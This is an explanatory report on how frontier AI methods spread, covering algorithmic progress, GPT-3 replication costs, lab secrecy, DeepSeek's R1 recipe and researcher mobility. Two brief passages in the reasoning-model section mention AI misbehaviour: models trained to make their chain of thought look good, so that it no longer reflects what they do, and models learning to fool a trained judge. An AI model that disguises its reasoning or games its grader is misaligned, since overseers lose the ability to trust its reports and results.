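# How frontier AI know-how spreads beyond the leading labs

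## What is frontier AI know-how, and in what forms does it spread?

Frontier AI know-how is what a company has to know to build the most capable AI models of its time: which designs work, how to clean and mix the training data, how to keep a large training run stable, and how to make the resulting model useful to customers. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest existing level of capability. A follower is any developer trying to reach a capability that a frontier lab already has, whether that developer is a start-up, a state programme or another frontier lab.

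Most of this know-how concerns language models, which consist largely of numbers. Training a model means feeding it enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusting the numbers until it predicts the text well. The resulting numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. A lab can keep that file on its own servers and sell only the model's answers. The knowledge of how to produce the weights is harder to contain, and it can reach less advanced developers even if the file is never shared or stolen.

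The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to progress at the frontier: compute (the hardware, software and infrastructure that do the calculating), data, and advances in algorithms. Know-how belongs mainly to the third. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, call a single piece of know-how an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The definition covers both ideas and the working code that implements them. It excludes hardware, raw data, model weights and knowledge that the whole field already shares.

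### Three kinds of insight

RAND sorts insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply.

Training insights change what a lab trains or how it trains it. For example, developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The 2022 finding known as Chinchilla, which can be stated in one sentence, was that a smaller model trained on more text does better for the same compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that this correction cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

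Post-training insights are ways to improve a model after its main training. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that people would prefer. This turns a system that only continues text into one that follows instructions, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

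Inference insights are about how to run a finished model. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which is faster than having the large model write every word.

Who can use an insight depends on the stage it applies to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that post-training and inference methods are cheap enough for a small team, or even one person, to apply to a model someone else has released. Training insights have historically brought the large and lasting gains, but only developers who can afford to train a model can use them.

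### How fast the methods improve

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less compute a developer needs over time to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicted standard test texts. They started from a known formula in which prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow, and added terms that let each unit of model size and data count for more each year. From the fitted formula, they estimated that the required compute halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a little under a threefold reduction per year.

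The estimate is now history, and it covers the main training phase only. A newer one comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined 38 tests and 179 models into a single capability scale. They then modelled capability as

C = k · log F + b

where F is the training compute, k is the gain in capability from using more compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With their values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the factor is about 6 a year, or a halving roughly every four and a half months. The trouble is k. They could estimate it from only three families of models, all of them Meta's Llama models, and depending on the family the answer runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year.

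Other work does not settle the size of the yearly gain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates it at about 3.5 times, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, a measure that includes post-training. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times. A threefold yearly gain is therefore a cautious estimate, and the evidence does not support a precise one.

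Algorithmic progress may also have no single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from older networks that read text in sequence to the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The Chinchilla correction accounts for most of the rest. Ho and colleagues had attributed only about a fifth of the total to the transformer. The newer analysis also finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. The 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from a decade of better methods, but the gain may be only about 20-fold for someone training a very small model.

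A follower who knew only the methods of two years ago would need about seven times as much compute as an up-to-date rival by the 2024 estimate, and about 36 times as much by the newer one. If progress comes in a few large jumps, these averages are misleading, because the follower's disadvantage depends mainly on whether it has missed a jump. Neither estimate measures what labs keep secret. The 2012–2023 data came from around 200 papers, so much of the progress they record happened in the open.

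### What decides how easily an insight escapes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to keep secret. One is its size. A person can memorise a tuning trick and repeat it in conversation, whereas a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Another is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. A handful of researchers can keep some methods to themselves, but many techniques are useless until engineers and operations staff have them too.

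Where an insight is held determines how someone could get it, and most insights are held in several places at once. The same training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so securing the code does not protect the other two copies.

The last of the four is whether outsiders can observe the know-how. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished product, but any customer can see, for example, that a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Followers may learn nothing about the method from this, but they get an existence proof. Knowing that something works spares them from searching among things that don't.

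An insight's value to whoever acquires it also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. Shelf life is how long it remains an advantage, which ends when a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently. At the frontier, independent discovery may not take long. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, the ten strongest models, from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, which puts them some months apart. Leaks would produce that pattern, but so would several good teams reading the same papers and having the same ideas.

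RAND found no sign that the most valuable insights are also the bulkiest, which would make them harder to leak. Participants in its workshop said the idea behind the transformer is compact enough to escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is expert judgment, not measurement, and of the twenty specialists, nearly all worked in security and one in AI research. The example is also hypothetical, since the transformer's inventors published the idea. But the Chinchilla result supports the point about size, since it was worth a factor of two or more and takes ten seconds to say.

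### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research, but it becomes outdated as newer models appear. A stolen method isn't a working product, but it improves the models the thief builds across successive generations. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

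Their worked example is human feedback. Suppose a rival had learned the core of the technique before its inventors described it publicly in 2017. The rival would still have needed its own language model, people to compare the answers, and engineers able to keep the training stable, which is difficult with this method. With these, it could have made every language model it trained from then on markedly more usable. Any such head start had a limited shelf life because it ended when the technique was published.

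The condition "given all that" is essential to the example, because a training recipe is worth little to someone without the compute, data and engineers to follow it, except as something to sell to a party that has them. Better methods made entry less expensive for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it still needed expensive hardware. Its models came close to leading American ones on several tests while apparently using about a tenth of the training compute, so people often cite it as proof that clever methods can replace hardware. However, its published figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the research and trial runs before it. RAND cites analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

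### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is know-how that people have put into papers, code or documents that others can copy. Tacit knowledge consists of people's skill and judgment, and it passes mainly through working together. The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi (Collins 2001), and Harry Collins gave the classic demonstration of it.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how a new type of gas laser spread. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran the device in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed all seven, and later five in North America. The laser was not large, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days.

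Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the sources included unpublished drafts and internal reports. Those who succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Four of the twelve links he traced involved someone moving temporarily. In two cases, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

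Part of the explanation is that scientists held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. The other part is that the people who had built the laser did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which another laboratory found impossible. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, and these worked perfectly well.

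Collins did not claim that his laser builders were typical. He chose a new, experimental field, where tacit knowledge was likely to be easy to find. He accepted that a later article, unusually detailed with scale drawings and part numbers, might be enough to build from, though the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors. AI is easier to copy than a laser in one respect, because a program, unlike an electrode, can be copied exactly. Whoever obtains the full code of a training system has much more than Collins's physicists got from a journal. But the code may not include the reasons for each choice or a record of what the lab tried and abandoned, and these become important as soon as the follower changes the hardware, the data or the size of the model.

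In Collins's laser study, the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much relevant expertise it already had, which helps reconcile those repeated visits with RAND's overheard phone call. Two people who both train large models for a living can share a compact idea in one conversation, but the same sentence is little help to a newcomer, who would need to hire the person who said it.

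Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes by which an adversary could obtain an insight without permission. With the lawful routes included, know-how leaves a frontier lab through these main channels:

- published papers and code
- researchers who change employers
- talks, interviews and private conversation
- chip makers, cloud providers and investors
- outside evaluators and human data vendors, the companies that hire people to write, rate or check training material
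- the model's own answers, which a follower can use to train another model (distillation)
- accidental disclosure
- theft

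## How much can a follower rebuild from published papers?

Published papers usually describe a frontier model's design and show that it works. A follower with plenty of computing power can often work out the rest within months, but one without it may be unable to build the model even with complete instructions. The best-studied case is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. OpenAI described it in detail but did not release the weights, and other developers built a dozen comparable models in a little over two years.

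### The race to match GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traces the development of nine language models, including GPT-3. Cottier did most of the work in 2022, using public documents and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He calls seven of the nine "GPT-3-like", meaning that training them to predict text took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations and that they use the whole network for every word. The other two were clearly weaker.

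DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under Google's parent company, was the first developer to build a better model than GPT-3. It finished the model, called Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but published nothing about it for another year. The first openly released model to match GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's announcement. Meta deliberately copied GPT-3's design and size, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them.

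The 23-month figure depends on what counts as matching GPT-3. Cottier counted a copy as successful if it scored within 2% of the original. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse on average over 14 tests, so it only just qualified. People who used both models complained that OPT-175B was much worse in practice, and Cottier later replied that he probably wouldn't class it as a successful replication if he were starting again. The wait was longer by a stricter standard. In mid-November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, he was 90% confident that nobody could yet download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

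Deliberate copying, which he calls replication, was rare. Apart from Meta, the only group he knew to be clearly attempting it was EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, whose GPT-NeoX project produced a smaller and weaker model. Most followers did incremental research, making a fairly small change to a known method and producing a comparable or better model. Some, such as Naver in Korean and Baidu in Chinese, wanted a model in their own language. Open publication, where the owner releases the model itself, became the main route only with OPT-175B, because far more people could download a finished model than could train one.

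Cottier also looked for multiple discovery, in which two groups have the same idea independently, and found little sign of it. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it, the formulas that predict how a model improves with size, data and compute. His 90% interval is one to 18 months.

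### What a copy cost

Cottier estimated what the original and Meta's copy required. The brackets give his 90% intervals.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
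| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's final training run cost about a seventh of OpenAI's, mainly because Meta had newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. The estimates for total compute, including trial runs, are less certain than those for the final run because the allowance for trials is based on the researcher's intuition and one expert's opinion.

Free software and data also helped followers. Several used Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, two public tools for training one model across many chips, and Meta trained OPT-175B partly on text that EleutherAI had collected and released. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the release of tools, data and smaller models makes it easier to build a large model that has not been released.

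He nevertheless concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. In the average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries (with a wide interval of 3 to 81) and about 31 times as much as gathering the raw training text. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. EleutherAI, which had skilled people but almost no money, trained its model on chips lent by a cloud company, with about a third of the compute used for GPT-3.

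Money and skill can partly replace each other, and he wrote down a simple model of how:

B = K · Q · c · D / U

B is the compute budget, Q is the number of operations in the final run, and c is the list price of renting the chips, per operation. D is the fraction of that price the developer pays. U is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves. K is the project's total compute divided by the final run's compute, so a team that needs many trials has a high K.

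For GPT-3, Q was about 3.14 × 10²³, and at 2022 prices Q · c comes to roughly $0.8 million. A top lab could make a copy for about $1 million if it owns its chips (D = 0.3), runs them at half their theoretical speed (U = 0.5) and uses no more compute on trials than on the final run (K = 2). A small team would need nearly $9 million if it rents its chips at a discount (D = 0.63), runs them at 30% of their theoretical speed (U = 0.3) and uses five times the compute of the final run in total (K = 5). Cottier thought four people with two years' experience of billion-parameter models could do this.

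With these illustrative inputs, the small team pays about nine times as much as the larger lab for the same published recipe. A factor of two comes from the larger lab's cheaper chips and a factor of four from its greater skill. The factor of four is a rough estimate of the added cost of lacking the tacit knowledge that the paper left out. He calls the model too simple but gives a 70% chance that its implications are broadly right.

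### The news that it works

Google and DeepMind had the chips, engineers and data before GPT-3 existed, so compute can't explain why they came after OpenAI. In Cottier's view, they didn't know how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow, until GPT-3 demonstrated both.

Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that labs like Google "clearly had the resources" to build an equivalent of GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority. DeepMind had started to enlarge its language models before GPT-3 came out, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on its Gopher model, said that OpenAI's result "did add an organizational push". Google had paid less attention to enlarging its models and took an estimated 18 months to pass GPT-3, with PaLM.

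OpenAI's scaling laws paper made the case for building very large models in January 2020, four months before GPT-3 was published. Few developers acted on it until they saw what GPT-3 could do. In Cottier's ranking, publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the followers most, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools.

The evidence for all this is a few recollections and dates. DeepMind took seven months to catch up, but it had already started, and Cottier considers its catch-up unusually fast.

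### What a paper gives and what it leaves out

The developers of all nine models published the architecture, the training process and the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that a team chooses before training, such as how strongly each batch of text may change the model. Good settings are expensive to find by trial, and Cottier estimates that having them saves 8% of the compute cost of copying a model (90% interval 1–20%). EleutherAI based its settings on GPT-3's because it could not afford its own search.

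Five of the nine developers kept their training code private, and only EleutherAI released its complete training text. One researcher guesses that having OpenAI's code would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks, and that the lack of a ready dataset delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. These delays are short compared with a wait of 23 months, although GPT-3 was simple by present standards and had little post-training to copy.

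Papers also seldom record what went wrong. Meta made an exception for OPT-175B and released the logbook of the training run with the code. A follower usually has to repeat the failures to learn from them, which is one reason for a high K in the formula above.

Infrastructure is hard to describe in a paper because each company has different hardware and designs its training around it. But the loss from poor infrastructure seems limited. Published figures from 2019 to 2024 show developers achieving 30% to 55% of theoretical speed, less than a twofold spread, and EleutherAI reached 38% with very little money.

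The training data may be a much larger omission. An informal comparison covered DeepMind's Gopher and two model families released two years later, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, all built on broadly the same published design. In that comparison, Gopher matched the other two on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short text, with roughly a tenth of the compute. It did so despite a disadvantage, because DeepMind trained it before the Chinchilla correction.

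The training text might explain the gap, though nothing in the Gopher paper obviously does. DeepMind had 2.1 terabytes of text from four million books, and drew more than a quarter of the training text from them. The other two teams used EleutherAI's public collection, which contains about a tenth of a terabyte of books. Better tuning could also explain the gap, and a comparison on one test can't separate the two effects. Either way, a follower who had copied the architecture exactly would have missed most of the advantage.

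### From full descriptions to silence

The GPT-3 paper of 2020 disclosed a lot by today's standards. OpenAI gave the number of layers, the learning rates and the proportions in which it mixed five sources of text, though it did not say what was in the two that were collections of books. OpenAI had already experimented with limiting what it released, by releasing GPT-2 in stages.

OpenAI stopped describing how it built its main models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report covers the model's test results and safety work at length. OpenAI said in the report that it would give no details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety.

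Cottier had expected something like this in 2022, when he put a 70% chance on the three leading developers publishing less. He reasoned that as models improve, developers have stronger reasons to protect their lead and intellectual property, avoid regulators' attention, and prevent misuse.

Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, the newspaper reported. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. OpenAI built GPT on the transformer design that Google published in 2017.

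DeepMind apparently had motives beyond narrow commercial advantage. The newspaper's sources said it had also held back research that showed Google's models doing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). All of this comes from one investigation, for which the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

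Researchers at Stanford and other institutions score AI developers each year on 100 indicators of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Companies disclosed least about their training data and training compute. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

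Companies' behaviour changed less than the fall suggests. The home page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had made several indicators more demanding and added companies they had never scored before, including xAI and DeepSeek. Transparency probably did fall, though. Stanford's separate AI Index for 2026 also found that the most advanced models were the least transparent, with little disclosure about their training, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

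Leading labs even became less regular in publishing safety documents. Fortune (2025) reported that in the spring of 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual model card, a short document on a model's properties and tests, and that OpenAI published its equivalent for Deep Research weeks after launch. A follower loses little from this, because such documents rarely contain methods.

OpenAI moved in the other direction in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well each of the company's models since GPT-3.5 predicts text once its main training is done. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports each model's log-perplexity, on which a lower number means better prediction. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Frontier labs usually guard such figures as trade secrets, and no other lab's are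 available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki accepted that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought a shared measure for safety rules was worth that.

Rivals can't learn OpenAI's methods from these numbers, but they may be able to work out which parts of its work produced gains, and when. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that the main training phase began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. His inference is plausible but uncertain, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during those years, which can shift the score.

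### The detailed reports from China

While the leading American labs were disclosing less, some Chinese developers published the most complete accounts of large models available. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model describes a network in which each layer has 256 small specialist parts. For each piece of text, the layer uses eight of these, plus an additional part that always runs. The report explains how to spread the work evenly among the parts, compress the model's working memory of earlier text, and train the model to predict several words ahead.

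Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, gave a similar account of its Kimi K2 model. The company raised the number of specialist parts to 384 and adapted Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights, to keep it stable at large scale. It reported training on 15.5 trillion pieces of text without any sudden jumps in the error. One practitioner estimates that Muon alone halves the compute needed.

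These accounts still leave out most of the data. For instance, Moonshot reports that it used a language model to rephrase texts on mathematics and general knowledge, and that this worked better than showing the same texts repeatedly, but it does not provide the texts.

Frontier labs can read these papers too. Cottier considers it one of the most important effects of diffusion that the leading developer advances faster by using what others share. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have taken from the Chinese reports, because these labs don't publish enough about their own methods to compare. A lab that publishes little can keep benefiting from its rivals' papers for as long as those rivals keep publishing and their governments let them.

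Chinese developers have stayed close to the leading labs even though those labs publish little. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). This is the company's own estimate, and papers are only one of the channels that could explain why the gap is so small.

### Reasoning models, from o1 to R1

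A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. The spread of this technique is a good test of how well secrecy about methods works, because OpenAI disclosed far less about its first reasoning model than about GPT-3.

OpenAI taught its o1-preview model to reason using reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the model for good results. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates the first results that gave the company confidence in this approach to mid-2023. OpenAI disclosed the approach more than a year later, in September 2024, when it released o1-preview, the first product built on it. The company reported that accuracy rose steadily both with more of this training and with more time to think, but it did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems.

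It also hid the chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. Pachocki says the main reason was to avoid pressure to train the chain of thought to look good, because developers who do that can no longer trust it as evidence of what the model is doing. A secondary reason was to stop rivals from training their own models on it.

Outsiders therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it involved, but they still had to find out what to reward. Many researchers suspected that o1 used one or both of two methods: grading every step of the reasoning, as OpenAI had done in research published the year before, and searching through a tree of partial solutions, as game-playing programs do.

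DeepSeek published its answer in January 2025 with a model called R1, whose weights anyone could download. The method was simpler than most people had guessed. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a fixed rule checks each of them, for example by comparing a number with the correct solution or running a piece of code. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

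where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Earlier methods needed a second large network to estimate how good an answer should be, and here the group average does that job. The fixed rule matters because a model can learn to fool a trained judge more easily than it can fool a check against the right answer.

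DeepSeek first applied this method to V3 without any worked examples. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages. It first trained the model on a small set of well-written solutions, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Next, it retrained the model on a selection of the model's own best answers, along with general material. The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning on requests of every kind.

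The paper also has a section on failures. DeepSeek tried grading individual steps and tree search, but could not make either work well at scale. This may have been as useful to other followers as the recipe, since these were the two methods they were most likely to be exploring. One capable team's failure does not prove that the methods can't work.

DeepSeek published its R1 paper without the problems and code it used to train the model. Within days, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project called Open-R1 to reconstruct them.

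DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview came out. No openly released model matched GPT-3 for 23 months, even though OpenAI had described it far more fully than o1-preview. R1 probably came sooner mainly because reasoning training is a post-training method, which DeepSeek could add cheaply to a strong model it already had.

The work also took longer than four months. DeepSeek had published the group-scoring method in February 2024, before o1 was released, so it was already pursuing reinforcement learning for mathematics. Whether it also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models is a separate dispute. But the order of events suggests that releasing a product helped others catch up, since OpenAI had the approach to itself for more than a year while it was entirely internal and for only a few months after the product went on sale.

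### How long a lab can hold a paper back, and what it pays

Labs can delay publication by months. Cottier estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind published the Gopher paper nine months later than it could have. Both companies seem to have delayed partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks both delays slowed followers significantly, though he did not calculate by how much.

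By a rough calculation from the rates of progress given earlier, a follower kept six months behind on every method needs about 1.7 times as much compute as the leader if better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, and about 2.4 times as much if they cut it sixfold. No embargo would keep a follower that far behind on everything, because other labs publish and the follower has ideas of its own. A company with large data centres can treat the extra compute as an expense, but a developer already at the limit of its budget may be unable to go ahead with the project.

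But researchers want credit for their work. Papers let people outside a company judge whose work was good, and a researcher who can't publish has less to show a future employer. Cottier suspects that labs kept publishing architectures and settings against their commercial interest because they needed to attract people who wanted to publish. He guessed that if respected researchers privately urged the leading labs to stop, there was only a 20% chance that this would keep even one more insight a year as important as Chinchilla from being published.

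Commercial pressure did what he doubted argument could do, and the labs have kept hiring. There is some resentment, with one former DeepMind researcher complaining that the company now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out", as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. But nobody seems to have measured how many people leave or turn down jobs because of publication rules. OpenAI has said little about how it builds its main models since 2023 and has remained at the frontier, so a company that can offer high pay and more compute than any university can evidently withstand any such losses. A smaller lab, with less of either, would find it harder to ask its researchers to work without publishing.

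## What does a researcher take along when changing labs?

A researcher who moves to a rival lab takes along much of what papers leave out, even without copying any files. They remember results and which experiments failed, have intuitions about large training runs, and usually stay in touch with former colleagues.

### What moves with a person

Remembered results are the easiest knowledge to pass on. If a lab takes months to find out how much computer code to mix into its training text, someone who worked on this can remember the answer as one number. Even a rough memory helps, because the next team may have to test only three mixtures instead of thirty.

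Knowledge of what failed may save even more work, since papers rarely report it. A researcher who has spent a few years at a frontier lab may know dozens of approaches that didn't work and can steer a new team away from them. The old employer will probably never find out, because skipping an experiment leaves no evidence.

Judgment about large training runs takes longest to acquire. When the error suddenly jumps during a run on thousands of chips, somebody has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, skip some of the data or change a setting. People learn this by doing it, and few companies can pay for runs of that size. Under Ben Cottier's cost formula, with his example values, a small team that gained a top lab's skill but still rented its chips could copy GPT-3 for about $2 million instead of nearly $9 million. The saving grows with the project. Someone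 whose judgment saves a tenth of the compute on a project that uses $500 million of it saves $50 million, which helps explain what labs pay for experience.

A researcher's contacts help the new lab recruit. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Knowledge can also flow back through these contacts to the researcher's former employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, a study of chip makers, found that companies became more likely to cite another company's patents after losing employees to it.

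A researcher who downloads code or documents before leaving, as xAI has accused a former engineer of doing, takes codified knowledge and usually breaks a contract. The download may also show up in the lab's logs. Taking only what one remembers can also be unlawful, because a specific secret recipe can remain the employer's property even when memorised. General skill and experience, however, belong to the researcher. When a former employee makes a good decision at a rival lab, it may be very hard to tell whether it came from a memorised secret or from general skill and experience.

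### Learning by hiring

Economists use the phrase "learning by hiring" for what a company gains when it employs people trained at a more advanced one. Much of the evidence comes from the computer chip industry. In *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) searched patents from 1975 to 1995 for engineers who had patented inventions first in the United States and later in South Korea or Taiwan. They found 78 probable matches and kept 28 after removing the doubtful ones.

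After moving, these 28 engineers kept using know-how from their old company. They filed 82 patents, which cited earlier patents 572 times. For each cited patent, the researchers picked a control, an uncited patent in the same technology class with the nearest application date. The engineer's old employer owned 8.39% of the cited patents but only 3.49% of the controls, a difference very unlikely to be chance (t = 3.52). Other patents from the engineers' old region were also slightly more common among the cited patents than among the controls, but that difference could easily be chance.

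The sample is small, and because patents are public, the citations show only that engineers kept building on their old employer's work, not that they passed on its secrets. Companies also choose whom they hire. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of their work was one factor in whether they moved. A company that improves after hiring someone may therefore owe this to the person's talent as much as to the old employer's knowledge.

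Samsung's history shows more clearly how the learning happened. It entered the memory chip business in 1983 by licensing a design from the American firm Micron, which was reluctant to reveal important know-how. Samsung therefore opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and staffed it with engineers from IBM, Intel and other American firms. Some Korean companies paid such recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives. American and Japanese competitors had predicted that Samsung would need more than three years to produce its first memory chip of this type. The laboratory mastered the design and production process in six months, and ten months later it had its own design for the next generation, which was rated better than Micron's. In 1989, 12 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had both studied and worked in the United States.

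In a companion paper, *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) found that a hired engineer was more likely to bring knowledge along when the hiring company was less bound to its own earlier technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already had, and when the engineer worked outside the company's core field. If AI is similar, a newcomer learns more by hiring a researcher from a frontier lab than another frontier lab does, since the other lab already has its own way of doing most things.

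### Counting the moves

The largest study of how AI workers move is *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They started from about 535 million employment records and traced moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. A job counted as AI work if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and a move counted when someone left such a job for another company.

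AI hiring became more concentrated over the period. In the three markets together, the top tenth of companies took 73.0% of the people leaving AI jobs in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. For all other work the figure stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was catching up with a degree of concentration that is normal elsewhere. Past hiring also attracted more hiring. Li and colleagues fitted a rule in which a company's rate of new hires is proportional to

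k^α

where k is the number of people it has already hired. With α = 1, a company with ten times as many past hires gets ten times as many new ones. In the United States α was 1.046 for AI work and 0.965 for other work, which makes the ratio about 11 for AI and about nine for the rest.

But the leading companies changed often. Li and colleagues defined the core as the top tenth of companies by a score that rises when a company hires from other high-scoring companies. On average, 72.6% of the American companies in the AI core were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the core for other work. Some of this turnover may be noise, because there are fewer AI job moves, so a few hires can shift a company's rank.

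The study is a poor guide to the frontier labs. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies, and treats all of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as one employer. It also leaves out China entirely, as well as moves between its three markets. Its definition of AI work is so broad that JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American companies. A similar keyword search in *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) identified about 1.2 million AI workers in the United States alone. The data end in 2022, before the bidding for researchers became intense.

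The main limitation is that Li and colleagues counted moves and did not measure the knowledge that moved. They came closest to measuring an effect when they compared company values. Companies that jumped up the ranking were afterwards worth about 10% more than similar companies that had not, although their profits did not clearly rise. The recruits' knowledge could explain the difference, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that good prospects could also have attracted both recruits and investors.

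### Moves between the leading labs

Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan reports that, by its count, 60% of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went straight to one of three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

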